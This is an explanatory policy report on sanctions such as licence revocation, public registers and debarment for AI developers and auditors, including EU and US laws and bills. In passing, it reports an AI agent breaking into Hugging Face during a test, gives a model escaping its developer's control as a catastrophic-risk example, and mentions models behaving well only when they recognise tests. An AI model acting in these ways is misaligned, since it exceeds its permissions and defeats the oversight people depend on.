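# Sanctions for AI safety and governance violations: revoking credentials, keeping permanent records and barring offenders from future work

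## What are revocation, permanent records and exclusion, and what can be taken away in AI?

Revocation, permanent records and exclusion are sanctions that take away standing, meaning the permission, reputation or access that a person or company needs to work in a field. Medicine, law, accounting, public contracting and scientific research have used them for decades. In AI they are mostly new, and many exist only as proposals. Governments have begun to place safety duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and private auditors have begun to check those companies' claims. Whether a loss of standing could enforce such duties depends a good deal on what standing people and companies in AI have to lose.

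Revocation is the withdrawal of a credential, meaning a licence, accreditation or certificate that lets its holder do certain work or claim a certain standing. It lasts for good or until the issuing body readmits the holder. Suspension withdraws the credential temporarily, until a set date or until the holder meets conditions for return. A permanent record lists a violation under the offender's name in a public register or a database that employers and regulators can search, and it stays there after any other penalty ends. Exclusion bars someone from future work. Its formal version is debarment, in which a government, funder or regulator refuses someone contracts, funding or a class of work, usually for a fixed period.

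Suppose an auditor signs a report stating that an AI model passed its safety tests, knowing that it failed them. A regulator could fine her. The body that accredited her could revoke the accreditation, an official register could list her name and what she did, and a government could bar her from auditing AI models for five years. People the model harmed might sue her for damages, and if the lie amounted to fraud, prosecutors could seek a prison sentence.

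A fine costs an auditor money but leaves her in business. Damages also cost her money, but they go to the victims and normally reflect the size of their loss. Prison takes away her liberty, and only a criminal court can impose it. Revocation, permanent records and exclusion target her ability to sign future reports. This difference matters more for a rich firm than for an individual, because the firm can treat a fine as a business expense but can't pay to restore a revoked accreditation. In practice the categories overlap. Revocation can cost far more income than a fine, prison also keeps the auditor from working, and a public record works much like exclusion if every client reads it and turns her away.

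### What the sanction is supposed to achieve

Punishing the auditor can serve several purposes, and a sanction can achieve one while failing at the rest. Specific deterrence changes her own later conduct, as when she returns from a suspension and reports honestly to avoid another. General deterrence discourages others from signing false reports. Incapacitation prevents harm by removing her from the work, whether or not the penalty deters anyone. Retribution rests on the view that she deserves to lose something for what she did, even if no future report improves. A profession may also expel her so that clients and the public can keep trusting the signatures of its other members.

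Evidence that a sanction serves one purpose can easily be mistaken for evidence that it serves another, as a hypothetical example shows. Of 1,000 auditors, 20 sign one false report each per year. A regulator catches ten of them and bars them for life. The next year there are ten false reports instead of 20, and the repeat-offence rate of the barred auditors (the share later found to have committed another violation) is zero. But the penalty deterred nobody. The ten auditors the regulator missed signed as many false reports as before, so the whole fall is due to incapacitation. Even this fall assumes that clients who wanted a false report did not find another willing auditor, and that the barred auditors did not work as consultants, drafting reports for others to sign.

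Now suppose the regulator suspends the ten for six months, and four of them lie again after they return. Comparing this 40% repeat-offence rate with the 2% of all auditors who lie in a given year would not show whether the suspension worked, because these ten were never typical auditors and some gap would exist whatever the regulator did. A fair test of specific deterrence would compare them with auditors who told similar lies and received only a warning. The 40% doesn't measure general deterrence either, since the other 990 may have become more careful after watching the case. To measure that, a researcher would have to compare periods or places with and without the threat of suspension. The researcher would also need some way to count undetected lies, because better concealment would also reduce the number of false reports discovered.

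The purposes can also conflict. If the accrediting body removes the auditor quietly, it incapacitates her just as effectively as a public expulsion would, but other auditors learn nothing and the public has no new reason for trust. Retribution is a claim about what she deserves, so data on conduct cannot confirm or refute it.

### Licences and certificates

How much revocation can do depends on whether a person may lawfully work without the credential. A mandatory licence is a legal requirement, so losing it ends the right to do the work. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026) gives familiar examples: only a licensed physician may prescribe, only a licensed attorney may appear in court, and a licensed engineer must sign off on a bridge. Someone who loses a voluntary certificate may keep working, but without the title, the seal and whatever confidence these gave to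 clients.

Revoking a mandatory licence prevents an offender from practising, at least where someone enforces the ban on unlicensed work. Revoking a voluntary certificate does so only if other people act on the revocation. An auditor who loses a voluntary certificate can keep signing reports if her clients never check whether she holds one.

Buyers can make voluntary accreditation work more like a legal requirement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments write audit requirements into public procurement, with the strictest rules for systems in areas such as health and defence. If purchasers accepted only reports from accredited auditors, an auditor without accreditation would lose that part of the market, even though accreditation would remain voluntary in law. Insurers and investors could have the same effect by insisting on accreditation.

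### Does anyone need a personal licence to build AI?

Lovén observes that the EU AI Act and US state laws regulate AI systems, and their duties fall mainly on the companies that develop or use those systems. These are the best-known AI laws, and they do not work through personal licences. A researcher at a frontier developer can lose their job and reputation, but has no equivalent of a medical licence that could be revoked.

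Nigeria comes closer with a general computing law, the *Computer Professionals (Registration Council of Nigeria) Act* of 1993, which makes it an offence to practise the profession for reward without registration. The Act defines practice to include paid professional help on "matters of principle or detail relating to the use of computational machinery", which on its face is wide enough to cover training an AI model. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and a fine of 5,000 naira, now worth a few US dollars.

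The Act also sets out a disciplinary procedure, in which an investigating panel decides whether to send a case to a disciplinary committee. The committee can reprimand members or strike them off the register for "infamous conduct" in a professional respect, an incompatible criminal conviction or a fraudulent registration. It cannot suspend them under that section. A member has 28 days to appeal to the Federal High Court, and the removal takes effect only once that time has passed without an appeal or the appeal has failed. Someone who has been struck off can return only with the committee's consent, and the committee can set a period during which it will not hear an application.

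Nigeria's council still asserts this power. Trust Radio's *CPN warns on cybersecurity threats, vows action against quackery* (2026) reports the council repeating that it is illegal to practise computing without registration and a valid licence. CLEAR's *Nigeria strengthens regulation and enforcement of IT sector* describes plans to monitor organisations that employ IT staff and to discipline people and firms without credentials. These plans suggest that many people now work unregistered, and striking off doesn't threaten them because they aren't on the register.

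Kenya has considered something similar. In June 2022, its parliament passed a bill that would have required information technology practitioners to hold a degree and a licence, shutting out self-taught workers. The president refused to sign it after the industry complained, according to TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI and robotics bill proposes a $6,250 fine for unregistered entities* (2024). The newer bill in that headline dealt with AI directly, and Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill 2023* files it under registration and licensing. But Techpoint Africa's *Kenya’s AI bill, reportedly proposing a 2-year jail term for unlicensed businesses* pointed out that the bill's text contained neither the fine nor the prison term reported in the press. A later version of *The Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill, 2023*, from the Robotics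 Society of Kenya, offers all Kenyans free individual membership and a register that anyone may inspect, but does not require people to be members to work in AI.

Kenya has since published a separate Artificial Intelligence Bill. EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) describes risk assessments, record-keeping and annual reports for the providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and mentions no licence for individuals. Other countries may have general computing laws like Nigeria's, so Nigeria may not be the only place where an AI developer could be working illegally without a licence. Neither Nigeria's Act nor the Kenyan proposals would create a licence specifically for building AI models.

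### What there is to withdraw

Even without personal licences, people and companies in AI depend on permissions and relationships that somebody else can end.

| What can go | Who can withdraw it | What the holder loses |
|---|---|---|
| Company authorisation | A regulator, where a law gives it the power | The right to sell or run a system |
| Auditor accreditation | An accrediting body, mostly still at the proposal stage | Recognition of its audits |
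| Professional certificate | The private association that issued it | A title and a seal |
| Management-system certificate | The certification body that audited the company | A claim to meet a standard |
| Public contracts | Government purchasers | Sales to the state |
| Research funding | Public and private funders | Grants, present or future |
| Publication venues | Journals and conferences | A place to present work |
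| Computing power | Cloud companies, or states that control chip exports | The means to train or run models |

These sanctions differ greatly in force. A developer that loses the right to sell a system loses a product, but a small laboratory that rents all its chips may have to stop work if its cloud provider closes its account. A developer that owns its data centres is far less exposed to that risk. Losing a grant or a conference place hurts an academic researcher much more than a company that funds its own research and publishes it on its website.

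Accreditation of frontier AI auditors is the least developed of the things that could be taken away. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme, overseen by an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke the credential. In the US, the proposed FRONTIER Act would have the government license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess frontier developers. For now, according to Brundage and colleagues, developers that give outsiders access to non-public information usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. An auditor working under such a contract stands to lose the next one, and because the developer decides who gets it, the developer could exclude an auditor who writes an honest but damaging report as readily as one who lies.

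Companies can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001 for their AI management system, the policies and procedures they use to handle AI risks. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the bodies that award these certificates. ISO, the international standards organisation, says that accreditation bodies also use it to assess those certifiers. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) lists procedures for suspending and withdrawing a company's certificate among the standard's contents. A false report could therefore endanger both the company's certificate and the certifier's accreditation. Neither credential is a licence to build models, and the company's certificate does not show that a particular model is safe.

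### How a voluntary AI certificate ends

ISACA, an association of information-systems auditors, offers a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). If the auditor in our example held one, her false report would breach ISACA's *Code of Professional Ethics*, which requires members to disclose all significant facts they know whose omission might distort the results. Anyone who witnesses a violation can file a report, which may lead to an investigation, and she could appeal against a corrective action. The code mentions only "disciplinary measures", but ISACA's *How do I maintain my AAIA?* makes compliance with the code a condition of keeping the certificate. Holders who fail to meet the conditions have their certificate revoked and must destroy it.

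The same page lists revocation as the penalty for much smaller failings too. A holder must complete ten hours of training a year and 30 over three years, pay an annual fee of $20 or $35, and produce evidence if ISACA audits the training record. ISACA's *How do I maintain my AAIR?* sets a similar rule for a certificate in AI risk. A client who hears only that ISACA has revoked someone's certificate therefore cannot tell whether the cause was fraud or an unpaid fee, which makes revocation a weaker sign of misconduct. ISACA also tells people who lost a credential over training requirements that in many cases they can have it reinstated, so revocation is not always final.

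AAIA holders must keep the earlier credential that qualified them for the certificate. ISACA's *Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites* shows that this can be an accounting qualification such as Certified Public Accountant, so an accountant who loses that qualification can lose the AAIA too. If ISACA revokes the AAIA, that does not by itself affect a state accounting licence, the credential whose loss would harm an accountant most.

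IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, awards the AI Governance Professional certificate. Its rules are most explicit about cheating in the examination. The IAPP handbook (2025) lets the certification director cancel a candidate's result, revoke their existing certificates and membership, and bar them from future examinations, which is a small, private form of debarment. The candidate has ten days to appeal to an advisory board. The handbook is vaguer about conduct at work. Holders promise to act with honesty and integrity, and they can appeal a revocation for conduct, but the handbook doesn't specify which penalties apply to which kinds of professional misconduct.

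PECB, a company that certifies individuals against international standards, ordinarily suspends a certificate before revoking it. Under its *Certification Rules and Policies*, holders who fall behind on fees or training have up to 12 months to catch up, and may not promote the certificate in the meantime. If they do not catch up, PECB can revoke it. It can also revoke a certificate if the holder breaches its ethics code or gives false information about the certificate's scope. Any of these associations could take away the title of the auditor in the false safety report case, but could not stop her from auditing.

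## What can AI developers lose under current laws and bills?

Frontier developers in the EU and the United States do not need a licence, so there is none to revoke. The main penalties under safety laws there are fines, though the EU can also take a model off the market. Several bills in the US Congress would let the government halt a model temporarily. One would go further and require companies to get permission to develop advanced AI, and the government could later revoke that permission.

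### Laws already passed

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine companies that develop general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also request that they restrict access to a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it, and it can fine a company that refuses to withdraw one. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, although models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet the Act's requirements. Withdrawal affects only the model concerned, so the company can keep selling its other models and training new ones.

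In 2026, the EU kept the Act's timetable for these developers but postponed the duties on high-risk systems, and therefore the fines for breaching them. Those duties now start in December 2027 for systems such as AI for hiring or credit scoring, and in August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The Act's heaviest fines, up to 7% of turnover or €35 million, are for banned practices such as social scoring, and the provisions on these fines have applied since August 2025.

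California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). These larger developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if they fail to publish required documents, fail to report a safety incident, make false statements about risk or depart from their own framework. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the law doesn't authorize anyone to suspend a developer.

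New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar disclosures and incident reports and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

### What the bills in Congress would add

The most detailed federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. A developer that broke its transparency or reporting duties would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. The largest developers would face the same penalty if they refused to give a licensed verification organisation the access it needed.

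The bill would also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless they registered every year. To register, a company would only have to pay a fee and file a form listing its names, offices, owners and contacts. The bill gives the government no power to cancel a registration because of unsafe conduct, so registration would not work like a safety licence. A company that failed to register would have to pay $10,000 a day, and a court could also order it to comply.

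A separate part of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Examples include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

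The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The order would take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, where the government would have to show adequate evidence, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. A final order could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it repeatedly with a new finding each time. The developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but the model would stay suspended in the meantime unless the court decided otherwise.

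Anyone who violated an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. By default, an order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by releasing an altered copy.

However, an emergency order is not a punishment, because past misconduct alone would not justify one and the Secretary would have to lift it once the imminent risk had passed. If its model turned out to be harmless, a developer that published a false safety report and left it uncorrected for a year could owe up to $365 million but still keep its right to develop AI.

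*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Trahan has since begun to rework the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Trahan's version would also let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, but the full text had not been published as of late November.

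The AI Kill Switch Act, also introduced in July 2026, would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar emergency power. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the department could throttle a model's capabilities, limit access to it, suspend it or shut it down, depending on the severity of the threat. Companies would have to maintain the technical means to carry out these orders. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order.

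This bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform company, during an internal test of an unreleased model. According to the article, the bill might not apply to the kind of breach that prompted it, because it covers only systems that a company offers to others and its definition of an incident excludes structured testing.

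Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the harshest penalties. Their bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, defined to include systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department sets safety rules. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and companies could face "the corporate death penalty".

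The summary does not define that penalty. Stoll wrote in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’* that the term generally means forcing a company to dissolve or revoking its authority to operate, and that Sanders's office did not say how this would work or what would happen to the company's assets. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* took it to mean a legal action that dissolves the company and cancels its charter. US companies normally get their charters from a state, so a federal law would need some way to override the state's decision.

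The sponsors unveiled the bill itself on 23 September, and press accounts of it are somewhat clearer. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models, and could lose their authorisation to operate. The government could also seize assets and intellectual property linked to a violation. Certain company decision-makers, and people outside the company, would face prison terms if they recklessly broke the law. A company might therefore survive as a legal entity but lose both its models and its permission to build more.

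Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If so, developers could face these penalties for products they already sell.

None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will have to start again. In September, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the Sanders bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats by Lau and colleagues' count, but that is too few to override a presidential veto. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the scope and timing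 of any new law are uncertain.

### How much is $1 million a day?

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, Fortune reported in December, citing The Wall Street Journal. That is about $137 million a day, so a penalty of $1 million a day would take roughly 0.7% of its revenue. Several violations at once would multiply the penalty, but a developer that gained more than $1 million a day by neglecting a single duty could still profit from neglecting it. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover would come to about $1.5 billion, or about four years of $1 million daily penalties.

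The same penalty would be far heavier for a smaller company. Some of the duties in the FRONTIER Act would begin once a developer had earned $50 million and spent $1 billion on AI over three years. Revenue at that level is about $46,000 a day, so the maximum penalty would be almost 22 times the company's daily revenue.

An order that stopped OpenAI from selling any of its models would cost it about $137 million a day in revenue, and customers who moved to a competitor might not come back. An order against a single model would cost less, and how much less would depend on how many customers would accept an older one. A startup that isn't selling anything yet has no revenue to lose, but its investors are paying for a future model, so a ban on training could put it out of business.

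Fines alone may not make a developer obey an emergency order. If obeying cost OpenAI $137 million a day and defying the order cost $10 million, or even the $20 million in the AI Kill Switch Act, defiance would be cheaper. Compliance would then depend mostly on the threat of prison for executives and the power of courts to enforce the order.

### How a development licence would work

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, has published one of the clearer designs for licensing developers. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would create an independent US agency that issued three types of licence. For a company planning a new model, the process would run roughly as follows:

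1. If training will take more than 10^25 computing operations, the company applies for a training licence. It submits detailed plans for managing the model's risks, including how to shut the model down.
2. The company trains the model in a data centre that holds a compute licence, which any facility above 10^17 operations per second would need. The operator has to track its hardware and check who its customers are.
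3. The regulator monitors the model during development and after release.
4. Businesses that want to build applications on the model apply for an application licence, stating the purpose and the sector. The regulator approves an application automatically if it closely resembles one already licensed and adds no significant capabilities.

The compute licence would cover quite small facilities. A data centre at the threshold of 10^17 operations per second would take just over three years to perform 10^25 operations, the training threshold, and finishing in 90 days would take about 13 of them. A low compute threshold makes it harder for an unlicensed developer to split a training run among small, unmonitored providers. The training threshold is also low, at a tenth of the one in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act.

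ControlAI's proposal would let an AI Security Board order the shutdown of dangerous models, but it does not describe how the regulator would revoke a licence. Its design suggests that the regulator could cancel a developer's training licence and tell licensed data centres to stop serving the developer, which they would have to do to protect their own licences. But a developer that owned its data centres would be responsible for cutting off its own access.

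Revocation would also affect businesses that had done nothing wrong. An application licence depends on a licensed model, so the regulator would have to decide, for example, whether a hospital could keep using a product built on the model while it looked for a replacement. If the developer had already published the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, no regulator could recall every copy.

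### Licences that run out

To revoke a licence, a regulator has to act, and often has to defend its decision in court. If the licence has an end date, however, the developer loses permission unless the regulator renews it. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed time-limited permission for whole companies. Under her National AI Charter Act framework, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, AI companies would need a federal charter that came up for renewal every ten years, and companies worth $1 billion or more would need the approval of Congress.

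Some researchers have suggested building the end date into AI chips. Each chip would work only while it held a valid licence, a small file that sets how long the chip may run or how many operations it may perform. The regulator would sign the file with a secret cryptographic key, and the chip would check the signature without an internet connection. The chip would count down its allowance as it ran, and at zero it would slow down or stop until it received a new licence. To stop a developer from training models, the regulator would only have to withhold new licences.

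The length of each licence determines how quickly the sanction takes effect. With 30-day licences, a developer could keep running its chips for up to 30 days after the regulator decided to stop it, and with one-year licences for up to a year. But with shorter licences, a delay or computer failure at the regulator could shut down developers that had broken no rule.

Under US administrative law, a company that applies for renewal on time can normally continue under its old licence until the agency decides. A chip that stopped on schedule would remove that protection, unless the regulator issued temporary licences while it considered the case. The system would fail if someone stole the signing key or found a way to reset the counter, and some older chips might never support it. For now, the system is only a research proposal, and neither the EU AI Act nor the FRONTIER Act requires it.

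### Does the US already license frontier models?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the US already has licensing in practice, based on events in the summer of 2026. On 2 June, an executive order on AI stated that the relevant section did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to remove them from public access. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. In August, the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for frontier models but did not publish it.

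In an ordinary licensing system, a company must ask permission before it acts, a regulator judges the request by known criteria, and acting without permission is an offence. The evidence only partly fits this description. The export controls show that the government can force a model off the market under existing law, but not that Anthropic needed permission to release it. OpenAI did wait for approval, but it had agreed to a request to do so, and it is unclear what would have happened if it had refused.

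The Center for American Progress replies that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, which the Pentagon had also designated a supply-chain risk, and that a request backed by such a threat is not really voluntary. This is plausible, although OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate. Two cases in a month do not establish a rule for every developer, and outsiders cannot check whether the framework contains one while it remains secret.

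"Informal veto" is a more accurate description than "licensing system". A veto can be worse for a developer because there is no published standard to meet and no formal refusal to appeal. The FRONTIER Act would limit this power by making emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration might still be able to restrict a model for another reason, such as keeping the technology from a foreign rival.

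### The case against licensing developers

The summer's events strengthen the objection that licensing gives the government too much discretion. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own, or secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of approval. Supporters of licensing can answer that officials already have much of this power, and that a statute could restrain it with published criteria, written reasons and access to the courts. ControlAI would also divide the regulator's commissioners roughly equally between the two parties. But courts are slow compared with the AI market, and a developer that won its case after six months might find its model already out of date.

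Licensing could also protect established companies from new ones. A start-up would have to prepare much the same risk plans as a large developer, but with less money to pay for them. ControlAI also suggests funding the regulator through fees. Large companies can influence the rules too. Broadband Breakfast reports that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the AI legislation in New York and Illinois.

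The usual reply is to license only the largest models, which cost so much to train that the paperwork adds little to the total. But as chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold such as 10^25 operations will cover smaller and smaller companies. The FRONTIER Act would let the government raise its thresholds but not lower them. This protects small developers, but if better training methods made dangerous models possible with less computing power, those models could fall below the thresholds.

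Waiting for approval would delay useful models too, and the Trump administration argues that heavy restrictions could make the US less competitive in AI. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, quoted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office in support of the AI Kill Switch Act, compares controls on AI to the brakes that let people drive fast. The comparison works only if, without controls, people would be too worried about accidents to use AI widely.

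Sanders's bill is meant to cause the delay. If an advanced model could do irreversible, catastrophic harm, revoking its developer's licence afterwards would come too late. Checking the model first could be worth a long wait, provided a regulator can recognise a dangerous model before its release. Otherwise, licensing would delay safe models without reliably stopping dangerous ones.

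## How would an AI auditor lose its licence?

The FRONTIER Act would require the organisations that check the largest AI developers to hold a licence, but it would not require developers to hold a safety licence themselves. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed IVO to assess its safeguards continually. To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its tests, methods and staff qualifications. It would then report at least every six months to the developer and to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who issues the licences.

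### Six grounds for revocation

The U.S. House of Representatives bill lists six findings, any of which would oblige the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence.

| Ground | Must the IVO have failed in some way? | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Its plan is materially misleading or inaccurate | Yes, but an honest mistake could count | It overstates its staff's expertise in biological weapons |
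| It departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work | Yes, but not necessarily on purpose | It skips the slowest tests to meet a deadline |
| It breaches its duties under the bill | Yes, but not necessarily on purpose | It files an urgent report late |
| A material change compromises its independence | No | An AI company buys its parent company |
| Models it verified fail the bill's risk standard | No, but it has a defence | Users get past safeguards that it judged adequate |
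| New technology makes its methods obsolete | No | Models learn to recognise its tests and behave well only during them |

None of the six requires proof that the IVO meant to do wrong, and even a careful, honest IVO could lose its licence. For instance, if an AI company bought the IVO's parent company, revocation would remove a conflict of interest without implying that the IVO's staff were at fault.

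Breach of duty is the broadest ground, because the bill sets no minimum for how serious the breach must be. For example, an IVO would have seven days to file a supplementary report after deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. On a literal reading, it could lose its licence for filing on the eighth day. Officials would probably avoid that result. Under general US administrative law, an agency must normally give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before revoking the licence, unless the violation was wilful or public safety requires faster action. The Under Secretary's rules would also have to cover corrective action by IVOs, and could make it a milder first step before revocation.

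The bill does not specify how long a revocation lasts or whether the IVO can reapply. The grounds for revocation may change, since Trahan's planned revision would expand independent verification, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### When a verified model fails

The hardest ground for revoking a licence to apply is the failure of a model that the IVO has verified. A model meets the bill's standard if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A model can therefore fail the standard without hurting anyone, and one that causes a disaster may still have met it if the disaster was improbable enough beforehand. The Under Secretary might have to estimate that probability after the disaster, when the risk would look more obvious than it had to the IVO.

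The IVO would keep its licence if it could prove that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes, and that the failure was due to the developer's inaction and not to any weakness in the IVO's own work.

Suppose an IVO reports in March that users can trick a model into explaining how to make a dangerous pathogen. The IVO recommends a stronger filter and a rule that only vetted laboratories may use the model for advanced biology. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. The developer installs the filter but leaves access open, and the IVO states in its opinion that this is inadequate. In September, users get past the filter and the Under Secretary finds that the model fails the standard. If restricting access would have solved the problem, the IVO keeps its licence.

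The IVO could lose its licence if these facts were slightly different. If it had recommended only the filter, its advice would have been inadequate even though it had spotted the danger. If it had recommended both measures but then signed an opinion that the filter alone was enough, its own mistake would have contributed to the failure. If the developer had hidden the evidence of the problem, the IVO would have had nothing to report. The bill contains no separate defence for an auditor whose client deceived it.

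The defence makes silence risky. If the licence is worth $50 million to the IVO, and staying silent about a minor weakness carries a 2% chance of losing it, the expected cost of silence is $1 million. A warning costs the IVO almost nothing because the developer pays for the fix, so the IVO has reason to recommend a $100 million fix even if it would barely reduce the risk. It could even list every weakness it can imagine, so that whatever went wrong later would already be in a report. The developer and the government would then struggle to pick out the serious warnings.

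The bill limits this tactic somewhat. Each fix must be adequate, so vague advice to improve security would not protect the IVO. The IVO's lead assessor must certify the report, and the developer must publish a redacted copy, which would let outsiders notice padding. The Under Secretary could also require IVOs to rank problems by severity.

But the developer chooses its IVO, which puts pressure on the IVO to warn too little. If a warning had a 10% chance of costing the IVO a $20 million contract, its expected cost would be $2 million, twice the cost of silence in the example. Whether IVOs gave too many warnings or too few would depend largely on how easily developers could replace them.

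### Does an IVO face any other penalty?

Revocation is the bill's only penalty specific to IVOs. The bill forbids them to knowingly make a material misrepresentation or omission in a report, but the fines in this part of the bill apply only to developers. The Attorney General could seek an injunction to enforce the bill's rules on verification. This power might cover a dishonest IVO, although it appears under the heading "Developer violations". An assessor who signed a false report could also face prosecution under general federal law, which makes it a crime to knowingly lie to a federal agency about something material.

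The bill would protect IVOs from most lawsuits after a disaster. An IVO that held a licence when it assessed a model would be immune from claims for losses caused by a catastrophic risk of that model. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and the claimant would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack that hurt nobody could recover nothing from the IVO, even if the IVO had lied about the model's safety. Revoking the licence later would not remove the immunity, because it depends on whether the IVO was licensed at the time of the assessment.

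Auditors have a reasonable case for some protection. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors usually have much less money than developers, and may refuse to examine the riskiest systems if one lawsuit could ruin them. But they recommend a narrower safe harbour, available only to auditors who follow established good practice, and they warn against a gap in which neither auditor nor developer is liable. The FRONTIER Act's immunity does not cover developers, so victims could still sue the company that built the model.

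Brundage and colleagues also worry that a developer might sue an auditor over an honest report that hurt the developer's share price. The bill's immunity doesn't appear to cover that case, because the developer's loss would come from the report and not from a catastrophe. An IVO could therefore have less protection from such a suit than from one brought by victims of a bad assessment.

### Should the auditor's clients suffer too?

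*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which a government commission would license several private regulators, which would compete to certify AI developers. A certified developer could not be sued for harm that other people caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Each private regulator would audit its developers once a year and could withdraw this protection from any that broke its rules.

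The commission could revoke a private regulator's licence for negligence, such as ignoring a developer's violations. That would end the liability protection of every company the regulator had certified. In Ball's example, companies A and B both choose the most lenient regulator. B's poorly supervised model causes a major harm, the commission revokes the regulator's licence, and A loses its protection as well. Ball argues that A would foresee this and choose a stricter regulator in the first place.

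The threat of revocation works only if A thinks revocation is likely enough. Suppose the lenient regulator saves A $10 million a year, and losing protection would cost it $500 million. A should then avoid that regulator if it puts the chance of revocation above 2% a year. But if five leading developers had chosen the same regulator, revocation would expose all five to lawsuits, including any that had behaved well. The commission might hesitate to do that, and developers could anticipate its hesitation. The threat would then be weakest when most of the industry had chosen the lenient regulator, which is the outcome Ball wants to prevent.

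Ball acknowledges that the sanction is a "blunt instrument", and intends its severity to make the commission save it for serious misconduct. Innocent companies would then not lose their protection over a regulator's trivial errors, but the commission would have little to use against a regulator that was merely careless. A compromise could let blameless companies keep their protection for a few months while they found a new regulator. This would make revocation easier to use, but it would also give companies less reason to avoid a lax regulator.

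### Smaller sanctions and a softer landing

Brundage and colleagues model their "auditor of auditors" on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which has overseen the auditors of US public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Their body would be a private non-profit with government-approved standards. It would inspect auditors, for example by having a second auditor repeat an assessment with the same access. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, impose fines or refer serious violations for enforcement.

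The accreditation would have tiers, with separate endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. If an auditor botched a biosecurity test, the accrediting body could in principle withdraw only that endorsement. This would let the body act on smaller failings without closing the whole firm.

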